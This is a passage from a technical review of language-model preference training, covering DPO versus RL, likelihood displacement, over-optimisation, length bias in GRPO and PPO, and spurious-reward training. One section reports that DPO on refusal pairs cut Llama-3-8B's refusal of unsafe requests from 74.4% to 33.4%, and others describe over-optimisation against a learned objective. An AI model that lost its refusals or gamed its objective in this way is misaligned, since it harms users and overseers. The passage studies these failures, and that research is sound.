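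### What the model can express

An ordinary reward model reads a whole response and outputs one number, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. Swamy and colleagues trained both kinds from the same checkpoint on the same pairs, and the ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately. Forcing the reward into a sum over tokens lowered accuracy, and adding DPO's reference policy lowered it further. They argue that this happens because a policy's token scores have to account for everything that might follow, which can be harder to learn than judging a finished response.

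If the model can't represent the optimum that DPO and RL share, the two methods also reach different approximations of it. DPO weights errors by how often each pair appears in the data, while RL weights them by how often the current policy produces each response.

### How a preferred response becomes less likely

Training also has to reach a good optimum, but the DPO loss can keep falling while the policy gets worse. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study what they call likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. This can happen because the loss depends on the policy only through the gap in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. The table shows the loss for three policies at β = 0.1.

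| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Anything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Preferred response gains | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.608 |
| Preferred response loses | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.489 |

The last policy has the lowest loss even though the preferred response's probability has fallen by three quarters, because the rejected response has lost nearly all of its probability.

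DPO can shift probability to a response that means the opposite of the preferred one. A language model scores a next token by taking the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for the token. When responses are single tokens, a DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the token vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents negativity. Moving the text's vector by the difference, (−1, 1), changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. The loss falls because "No" gains on "Never", but the score of "Yes" rises the most.

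Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and labelled a refusal as better than an answer. A separate reward model broke ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on test prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. RL with a reward that scored refusals above compliance would probably have corrected the drop in refusals,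 because the policy would have sampled the harmful answers and received low scores for them.

The cause, in their analysis, is pairs that look too similar to the model. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors at each position of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same for the rejected one. Their similarity score is

$$\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

In tests on general preference data, training on pairs with higher scores lowered the preferred responses' probability more, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. On the refusal task, training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop in refusals. It also raised the refusal rate more than adding a loss term that directly favours the preferred response. Filtering did not change the preference rule, so the change came from the choice of training pairs.

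Displacement is often harmless, and some is expected. Before DPO, developers often train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses. If it imitates them perfectly, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is zero when the policy matches the reference model and negative otherwise. Any change to the policy's distribution therefore lowers the responses' average log-probability. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, as this average fell, summary quality rose at first and then declined.

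### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model that RL could exploit, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two related methods that use different loss functions on the same kind of preference pairs, and tried seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones, and the models' win rate served as the gold reward.

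As the divergence from the reference grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a small β, which allows more divergence, did best after a quarter of a pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. Its squared loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two responses, so the loss stops falling once the policy reaches that gap.

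The win rates fit a curve from earlier work on reward models,

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the match doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. In RL, over-optimisation typically involves a reward model that overrates some of the policy's samples. These runs never scored a fresh sample during training, so the decline must come from the pairs and from the way that fitting them changed the policy elsewhere.

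Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs during training was clearly related to the win rate.

### Fresh samples from the same preferences

Early comparisons between DPO and PPO often changed several things at once. In 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues reported that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments on dialogue and programming. They had improved PPO with larger batches, normalised advantages and a reference policy that gradually follows the policy being trained. A moving reference changes the optimum, so this version of PPO would have a different target from DPO even with the same reward. In tasks with a true reward, PPO can also use the score directly, while DPO learns only which response won.

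*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), by Ivison and colleagues, gave both methods preference data with the same structure. It also tested better reward models and different training prompts for PPO. These changes can give PPO information that the original preference pairs don't contain.

Tang and colleagues, also in 2024, compared online methods, which sample from the policy during training, with offline methods, which use a fixed dataset. According to Swamy and colleagues, Tang's group ruled out several explanations for the online methods' advantage and concluded that feedback on the policy's own samples is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels for those samples come from a reward model trained on the same offline pairs. Scoring more samples this way can't create new information about what people prefer.

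Their own experiment comes closest to holding the preference information fixed. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with the DPO loss and the same hyperparameters in both the offline and online runs. The offline run used human preference pairs. For the online run, they trained a reward model on those same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint and adding only one linear layer. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and used the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new preference pair.

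With the same number of updates, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data varied. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. So offline DPO hadn't extracted all the information in the preferences, although in principle it could have.

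Swamy and colleagues think online training's advantage comes from tasks where judging a response is simpler than writing one. On their account, the reward model learns a simple rule, and online training then searches only among policies that are good under simple rules. They tested this on two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. Online training added about 1 point at most when the summaries were two words long, and nothing when the reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, which a judge would have to memorise.

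These results fit the theory, but another of their experiments suggests that the source of the pairs matters too. When they replaced the human data with pairs sampled from the starting policy and labelled by GPT-4o, offline DPO roughly matched online DPO from the same start. The offline pairs were now closer to what the policy produces, which may have removed part of offline DPO's disadvantage. The labels also now came from the same model that judged the final summaries, which could also have helped the offline run. A second, online round after offline DPO still improved the results.

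### Fifty-one algorithms in one codebase

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) implemented 51 training algorithms in one codebase and carried out about 240 training runs. The reported comparisons cover eight algorithms at up to four model sizes and 20 DPO variants (counting plain DPO) at one size, so they leave out most of the 51. All runs trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

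Li trained each variant five times at 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%. SimPO, which drops the reference policy and adjusts for length, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points above plain DPO, but the difference wasn't significant after Li corrected for 19 comparisons. Li claims that five runs are enough to detect differences of 1 point, which is hard to believe when a difference of 4.1 points wasn't significant. The results justify scepticism about claims for new loss functions, but they don't show that the variants are equivalent. Li also used each variant's published defaults instead of tuning it for the task.

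Li's program had a seeding bug. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training data, uses a seed of 0 unless it is given another, and Li's program didn't give it one. All runs of a given non-RL method therefore saw the data in the same order. Three DPO runs with different seeds at 1.5 billion parameters all scored exactly 51.18%. After Li fixed the bug, they scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, so the original order had been a lucky one. Li reran the main comparison at that size, but in the study of 20 variants, 12 still had identical final losses across their five seeds. These identical losses are hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy that the paper reports for every variant.

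The main comparison includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate correct solutions, and SGRPO, a version of GRPO. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. The "lenient" column gives accuracy when a wider range of answer formats is accepted.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
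| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO moves from last place at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion, while supervised fine-tuning drops from the best offline method to the worst. But under lenient scoring, SimPO is second from last at the larger size, so its rise is mostly a matter of formatting. The 7-billion-parameter runs also show no variation between seeds for DPO and SimPO, which suggests that the bug affected them and that each result amounts to a single run. SimPO's lead of 2 points over DPO is smaller than the 4-point gap between two corrected DPO runs at 3 billion parameters. (The largest models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but at 3 billion parameters this made little difference.)

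At 1.5 billion parameters, the choice among five methods changes accuracy by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, which the models trained on, but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of problems they did not train on. With 5,000 test problems and accuracies near 27%, each MATH score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the MATH scores don't reliably rank the methods.

The 8.9-point gap between SGRPO and DPO isn't due only to the optimiser either, because SGRPO learned from scores on its own fresh attempts with no KL penalty, while DPO learned from ready-made pairs with β at 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning was given the correct solutions. The study also has no online RL results at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it can't show whether SGRPO keeps its lead at those sizes.

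Accuracy is also a narrow measure of what a policy has learned. The methods differed by less than 1 point on Li's general benchmarks, which test science and common sense. A model could match another on all of these tests and still refuse far fewer unsafe requests, as happened with DPO in the experiment by Razin and colleagues.

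## When do longer answers come from the loss function and not the reward?

Response length is the best-studied behaviour that a correctness reward doesn't score. A correct 100-token solution and a correct 1,000-token solution get the same reward, yet answers often get much longer during RL. Many researchers have taken this growth as a sign that the model is learning to reason.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, separate two causes of changes in response length. Length can change because of the reward, either because longer answers are right more often or because the reward scores length itself (some learned reward models give long answers higher scores). It can also change because the loss function weights long and short responses differently, which can make responses longer even when the extra text doesn't help.

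### Dividing by length

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage $A_i$. It averages the loss over the response's $L_i$ tokens, then over the group, so each token's weight in the update is $A_i/L_i$. If two of four responses are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so their tokens have weights of $1/L_i$ and $-1/L_i$.

| Response | Advantage | Weight per token, divided by length | Weight per token, undivided |
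|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +1 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +1 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −1 |

With the division, training discourages each token of the long wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of the short one. Among right answers, training encourages each token of the short one more strongly.

The division can affect the length of answers even though each response still has a total weight of +1 or −1. An answer's length often depends on a few tokens, such as a "Wait" where the model could have stopped, so the weight on those tokens matters most. Suppose the first token decides which of the four responses the model writes, and each has a 25% chance. A small update that raises the chance of the short right answer to 30% raises that of the long right answer only to 25.5%. It cuts the short wrong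 answer to 20% and the long wrong answer only to 24.5%. The average wrong answer grows from 550 tokens to 596, and the average right answer shrinks from 550 to 514, while the overall average stays at 550. Without the division, all three averages would stay at 550.

### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, the variant used in two of the KL sweeps described earlier. It removes GRPO's division by response length and by the standard deviation. An implementation can replace the response length with a constant, such as the maximum response length, without favouring long or short answers. Dr. GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor.

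Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and no KL penalty. Under both methods, responses got longer as the reward rose. GRPO's responses kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, but Dr. GRPO's levelled off. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was maintained. The two methods differed in length in the same way on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining.

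The direction of the result is what the bias would produce, but the experiment changed two things at once. Dropping the standard deviation gives less weight to hard prompts, which tend to get long answers, so that change could also have affected length.

PPO's formula sums the tokens' contributions without dividing by response length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO codebases they checked, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. The division was in the code before GRPO was published. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so averaging over tokens only divides by a constant. Two well-known projects that reported growing responses under PPO used code with this bias, so their results don't show that the growth happens without it.

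In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tracked the lengths of right and wrong answers while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with two simpler methods that also learn from the current policy's samples, one that only makes right answers more likely and one that also makes wrong answers less likely. Under GRPO and the method that used both kinds of answer, wrong answers shortened at first and then grew substantially, while right answers grew only slightly. Under the method that used only right answers, right and wrong answers stayed at similar lengths.

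Training on wrong answers therefore seems to contribute to the growth in length. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to how GRPO divides the advantage among a response's tokens, but they removed the wrong answers and kept that division, so their comparison can't isolate its effect. Also, as a policy learns to solve the easy puzzles during training, a larger share of its remaining wrong answers comes from hard ones. This shift was probably smaller for the method that used only right answers, because it solved 54% of the test puzzles, compared with GRPO's 71%.

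### How λ affects length in PPO

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) make a separate argument about λ, the PPO setting that controls how far back from the end of a response the final result affects the advantages.

Suppose the value function's prediction barely changes along a response, and the reward at the end differs from the last prediction by $R$. With λ = 0.95, the last token gets an advantage of $R$, the one before it $0.95R$, the one before that about $0.90R$, and so on. In a long response these add up to about $20R$, whatever the length. Averaging over $T$ tokens gives $20R/T$. Their theorem states the general result, leaving out errors in the value function:

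$$\text{loss}\;\propto\;-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}\quad(\lambda<1),\qquad \text{loss}\;\propto\;-R\quad(\lambda=1).$$

If $R$ is −0.5, the loss is about 0.1 for a 100-token response and 0.01 for a 1,000-token response. If $R$ is +1, the corresponding losses are about −0.2 and −0.02. Since training lowers the loss, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. With λ = 1, the loss no longer depends on length in this way, but errors in the value function add up along the response, which they say makes training slower or unstable.

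The theorem isn't fully independent of the Dr. GRPO argument, because its $T$ comes from averaging over the response. Without that averaging, the total would be about $20R$ for any long response. It is also doubtful that a smaller loss means a response is favoured. The program samples the responses before it calculates the loss, so the update can only change token probabilities and can't lower the loss by swapping in longer responses.

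The position of the penalty might explain longer answers more directly. With λ = 0.95, the last 20 tokens carry about 64% of the total weight. A failed response therefore mostly trains the model not to end that way, and one alternative is to keep writing.

The size of the value errors matters too. For a response of 10,000 tokens, the theorem's main term is $0.002R$, while its bound on the error is 20 times the largest change in predicted value from one token to the next. In the worst case, changes just above $0.0001R$ would outweigh the main term.

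To test the idea, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response scored −0.5. Responses grew longer and the loss fell. The falling loss is weak evidence, since dividing by a greater response length lowers it automatically. The longer responses are better evidence, because a constant reward can't favour long answers. However, this growth depends on an imperfect value function. If the value function had learned to predict −0.5, $R$ would be zero, which would violate the theorem's assumption that $R$ keeps the same sign as the reward.

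On the same four problems, every response in a GRPO group scored the same, so the advantages were all zero. The model's outputs still shrank to under 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues think this happened because short responses incur a smaller KL penalty. That explanation is incomplete, because the model started at the reference policy, where the penalty is already zero.

They also trained on three sets of four problems that the model solved between 16% and 38% of the time. Accuracy rose and responses got shorter under both PPO and GRPO. This fits their theory, but it would also happen if the model's shorter attempts were right more often than its longer ones.

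### When the bias shortens answers

GSPO is a GRPO variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. It also divides by response length. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, with both methods, changing only the loss function. Responses got longer under GRPO but gradually collapsed to a much shorter length under GSPO, which had the stronger effect.

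They attribute the difference to clipping. In GRPO, right and wrong answers contribute about equally to the update, so the preference for short right answers and the preference for long wrong answers roughly cancel out, and they consider GRPO's own bias "not very significant". GSPO's clipping discards many more tokens. In their experiments, wrong answers were excluded from the update once their average probability per token had fallen by 0.2%, but right answers were excluded only after a rise of 0.25%. More wrong answers than right ones were therefore excluded, so the preference for short right answers outweighed the preference for long wrong ones.

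The LUSPO correction multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. The table compares average response length in tokens and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

| Model | GSPO length | LUSPO length | GSPO accuracy | LUSPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

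Thirty problems is a small sample, but the smaller model also improved from 71.0% to 78.4% on the 500 problems in MATH-500. Removing the division lengthened answers here but shortened them in the Dr. GRPO experiment, so the division has no fixed effect on average length.

Response length also depended on the training questions. GSPO shortened the image model's responses when the model was trained on one set of science and chart questions, but lengthened them when Liu, Yin and colleagues added a set of harder mathematics problems. The reward in these experiments included a penalty of up to 0.3 for responses close to the maximum length. Both algorithms had the same penalty, so it doesn't by itself explain why GRPO and GSPO affected length differently.

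### Does GRPO only amplify what is in the samples?

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, argue that GRPO has no length bias of its own. Their paper is mainly about a method that locates the first mistake in a wrong answer, but an appendix works out the pressure that GRPO puts on length. Each response contains one token that ends it, and every other token continues it. Making a continuing token more likely tends to lengthen responses, while making the ending token more likely shortens them. Han and colleagues add up the advantages on all the continuing tokens in a group and subtract those on the ending tokens. Since the advantages of a group's responses sum to zero, the result is

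$$\Phi=N\sigma\,(\bar L_{\text{right}}-\bar L_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $N$ is the number of responses, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their rewards, and the two $\bar L$ terms the average lengths of right and wrong answers. The pressure is towards longer responses only if the right answers in the group are longer on average. GRPO would then amplify a correlation that the policy's samples already contain.

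This seems to contradict Liu, Chen and colleagues because the two papers analyse different loss functions. *Cliff* uses a version of GRPO that averages over all the tokens in a group at once, without dividing by each response's own length, so each token has the same weight whether its response is long or short. In that respect it resembles Dr. GRPO, and the formula describes what happens without the disputed term.

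The same count for GRPO with the division gives

$$\Phi_{\text{div}}=2N\sigma\left(\overline{1/L}_{\text{wrong}}-\overline{1/L}_{\text{right}}\right),$$

where the bars mark averages of $1/L$. In the earlier example with four responses, this is zero, just as it is without the division. Yet wrong answers in that example grew and right answers shrank. The count measures the net pressure on a whole group and misses a shift within the wrong answers, which is the shift that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe. Both claims can be true.

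The two formulas may also explain why removing the division had opposite effects in the Dr. GRPO and LUSPO experiments. In a group of eight answers, with four right ones of 400 tokens and four wrong ones of 600, $\Phi$ is −800 without the division, which is a strong pressure to shorten. With the division, $\Phi_{\text{div}}$ is only about −0.007, or −3 after scaling up to allow for the smaller weight on every token. By this calculation, the division nearly cancels the pressure towards whichever length succeeds more often. Removing it would then shorten answers where wrong ones are longer, as may have happened with Dr. GRPO, and lengthen them where right ones are longer, as may have happened with LUSPO.

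Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the count is crude because it treats a token in the middle of an equation, where the model would never have stopped, the same as one at a natural stopping point. The correlation in the samples can also be partly artificial, because cutting responses off at a maximum length makes the longest ones wrong, however good their reasoning is.

Fatemi and colleagues raise a different objection to the Dr. GRPO explanation: a longer response adds more terms to the sum as well as dividing it by a larger number. They are right about the value of the loss, which doesn't depend on length when every token has the same advantage. But the weight on each token shrinks as the response gets longer. They use this fact in their own theorem about right answers, where they compare the first tokens of a short and a long response and find that those of the short one are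 usually reinforced more strongly.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on only its right answers or only its wrong ones. To check whether the bias had distorted their results, they repeated both runs without the division. Their main findings held. For example, capping responses at 8,192 tokens still hurt the model trained on wrong answers more than the one trained on right answers.

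This result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show that length was unaffected, but it does give an indirect clue. With the division, the cap lowered AIME 2024 accuracy by 5.3 points for the model trained on wrong answers and 3.8 points for the one trained on right answers. Without it, the drops were 4.9 and 3.7 points. The gap therefore narrowed only from 1.5 to 1.2 points, and a second benchmark showed a similar pattern. Learning from wrong answers may make a model depend on long responses for reasons other than the division, although the differences are small.

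### Length as evidence of reasoning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model that made growing responses famous, with GRPO directly from a base model. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared R1-Zero with that base model on 500 mathematics questions. The average right answer grew about eightfold, from 621 characters to 4,965, and so did the average wrong answer, from 1,039 to 8,206. GRPO's division by length favours short right answers, so it can't easily explain why they grew as much as the wrong ones. Part of the increase may come from R1-Zero solving harder questions that need longer solutions, but some of it probably reflects longer reasoning that earned reward.

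Longer answers may not contain better reasoning. Researchers often cite self-reflection, where a model stops to check or reconsider its work, as a sign that reasoning has improved. The base model already did this before RL, but R1-Zero did it more often. Liu, Chen and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero responses to each question where self-reflection occurred. For nearly half of these questions, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

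Fatemi and colleagues shortened the responses of reasoning models by training them further with PPO on just eight mathematics problems. The models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and had already been trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. On three mathematics benchmarks, responses became 37–63% shorter and accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points. The paper describes accuracy as preserved because a gain on science questions raised the average. The researchers selected checkpoints for short responses, so checkpoints chosen another way might show a worse trade-off. Even so, the small drop in accuracy shows that the models didn't need most of the removed text to reach their answers.

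The extra text isn't always wasted, as the LUSPO results show, and a long attempt can reach a right answer by chance, which training then reinforces. A rising average length is therefore consistent with both better reasoning and a loss function that penalises long failures lightly. The case for better reasoning is stronger if right answers to the same problems get longer, accuracy improves as they do, and responses still grow when the division is removed. If the reward has levelled off while responses keep growing, as in the GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss function is the more likely cause.

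## Why can training on random rewards improve a model?

A random reward, such as a coin toss for each response, contains no information about which responses are correct. Any systematic change in the policy must therefore come from the optimiser, the prompts or the starting model.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematics training, on mathematics problems. They changed only the reward, except that for the wrong-label reward they also limited the training questions to those where the starting model's most common answer was wrong. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training, and the table shows the gains after 300 steps.

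| A response earns 1 if it... | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| matches a wrong label | 24.1 |
| wins a coin toss | 21.4 |
| contains a boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

A gain of 21.4 points is far too large to be explained by chance variation on the 500 test questions. The coin toss is the only one of these rewards that ignores the response entirely, because wrong labels are often close to the right answer and the boxed-answer reward trains the model to use a format.

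The effect didn't carry over to most other models. Shao and colleagues report that OLMo2-7B stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and improved significantly only with true ones. Llama models gained little or got worse. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models showed clear gains only from rewards other than the random one.

### Why the average update is zero

Suppose the policy writes $N$ responses to a prompt, and each earns a reward of 1 with probability $\gamma$. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, and every response has the same chance of a high or low advantage, whatever it contains. Each response's advantage therefore averages zero over the coin tosses. The tosses don't affect the responses already written, so without clipping

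$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)\,\Big|\,y_1,\dots,y_N\right]=\sum_i\mathbb{E}[A_i]\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)=0.$$

Random rewards do not by themselves favour whatever the model does most. Suppose 65 of 100 responses use Python and a fair coin decides each reward. On average, more Python responses than others are rewarded, but as many Python responses go unrewarded as rewarded. Subtracting the group's mean reward turns each missing reward into a penalty, so the two effects cancel on average.

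Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, give a more general version of this result. When errors are random, they scale the useful part of the update by

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ is the chance that a wrong answer earns a reward and $\rho^-$ the chance that a right answer doesn't. For a coin toss these are $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$, so $J$ is zero for every $\gamma$. In one experiment they cite, Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were the wrong way round, but it learned nothing when half were.

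The policy still moves even though the average update is zero. In any one batch, some responses are rewarded by chance and training makes them more likely, so the policy takes a random walk. Adam's rescaling keeps the steps from shrinking when the gradient is only noise. The calculation that gives a zero average also covers only the first update on a batch. Later updates start from a policy that the same random rewards have already changed, which leaves small effects even without clipping.

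### How clipping could favour likely tokens

Clipping makes the average update non-zero once a token's probability has moved far enough. With the usual limit of 0.2, GRPO ignores positive advantages once the probability has risen by more than 20%, and negative ones once it has fallen by more than 20%. The table shows the effect on a likely and an unlikely token when advantages of +1 and −1 are equally probable.

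| Probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | Advantage of +1 | Advantage of −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.12 | Counts | Counts | None |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.76 | Counts | Ignored | Up |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.40 | Ignored | Counts | Down |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.60 | Counts | Ignored | Up |

The likely token's upper limit would be $0.85\times1.2=1.02$. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never counteracts an increase in this token's probability, but it does counteract a large decrease. For the unlikely token, it counteracts large changes in both directions. Over many batches, this could make likely tokens even more likely and so reinforce the model's existing tendencies.

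The push is weaker than this suggests, because it starts only after the likely token has lost a fifth of its probability, so at first it only restores some of what was lost. The table also relies on the assumption that a token's change in probability is independent of its own reward, which is only roughly true within a batch.

Two experiments support the clipping explanation. Shao and colleagues removed clipping from their random-reward training in three ways, two of which did so by taking only one update per batch. None of these runs reproduced the improvement over 650 steps, although performance sometimes rose or fell by chance in further runs with other seeds. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two options with equal average reward, and it favoured whichever option was more likely at the start, whereas REINFORCE did not.

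### What gets amplified: habits or leaked answers?

Clipping favours the model's likely responses whether they are good or bad, so accuracy rises only if the likely responses are also the better ones. Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning, where the model writes Python as part of its solution and then makes up the output because it can't run the code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before RL. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code reasoning to 95.6%.

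Two further experiments directly changed whether models used Python. Forcing answers to begin with a sentence about using Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo models. The boxed-answer reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was combined with a ban on Python.

Code reasoning probably explains only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share of Python answers from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted overall accuracy to about 59.5%, an increase less than half as large as the one measured. Shao and colleagues present code reasoning as a case study and mention less repetition as another possible cause. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, even though the model almost never wrote code.

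Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model mostly recalls leaked answers. When given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem exactly. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

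Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions to remove leakage, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 or 10 steps. The true reward gave partial credit for near misses because the answers were long decimals. With that reward, the policy improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 samples from the starting model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these gains faded on the 10-step problems, while inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

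This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than leakage. They test long calculations, where writing Python without running it may not help, so the code explanation could also predict this failure. Wu and colleagues also say that the model gives its tokens lower probabilities on these problems, which would weaken the clipping effect. They rely on clipping to explain how the leaked answers become more likely, so the clipping and leakage explanations are compatible.

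A cleaner test would keep the original training problems and use new test problems of the same kind. Shao and colleagues came closest to this, and found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME competition. But on the 2025 competition, written after the models' training data cutoff, the rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits the leakage explanation, though both tests are small.

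*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts that contained only random tokens and an instruction to solve the maths problem. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Leakage of the training problems can't explain this gain, because the prompts contained no questions. Training on random tokens without the instruction gave a sharply different result. The instruction also specified how to write the final answer, so some of the gain may come from learning the format. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

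### Is the clipping bias large enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with hyperparameters from *Spurious Rewards* and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it.

They also prove a bound on the size of the clipping term in GRPO's objective. At their settings, the unclipped term is on average at least about 17 times as large, so they conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

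The bound is weaker evidence than the training runs, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. The unclipped term points in a random direction each time, so after $n$ updates its total grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. A steady bias grows as $n$. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would catch up after about $17^2=289$ updates, and the original experiment ran for 300 steps. (The bound also concerns the value of the objective, whereas the policy moves according to its gradient.)

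Chen and colleagues think clipping mainly affects entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. In their experiments, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy sometimes improved either way, so lower entropy can't explain all the gains. They suggest that concentrating probability helps when the model's most likely answers are already right and can hurt when they are wrong.

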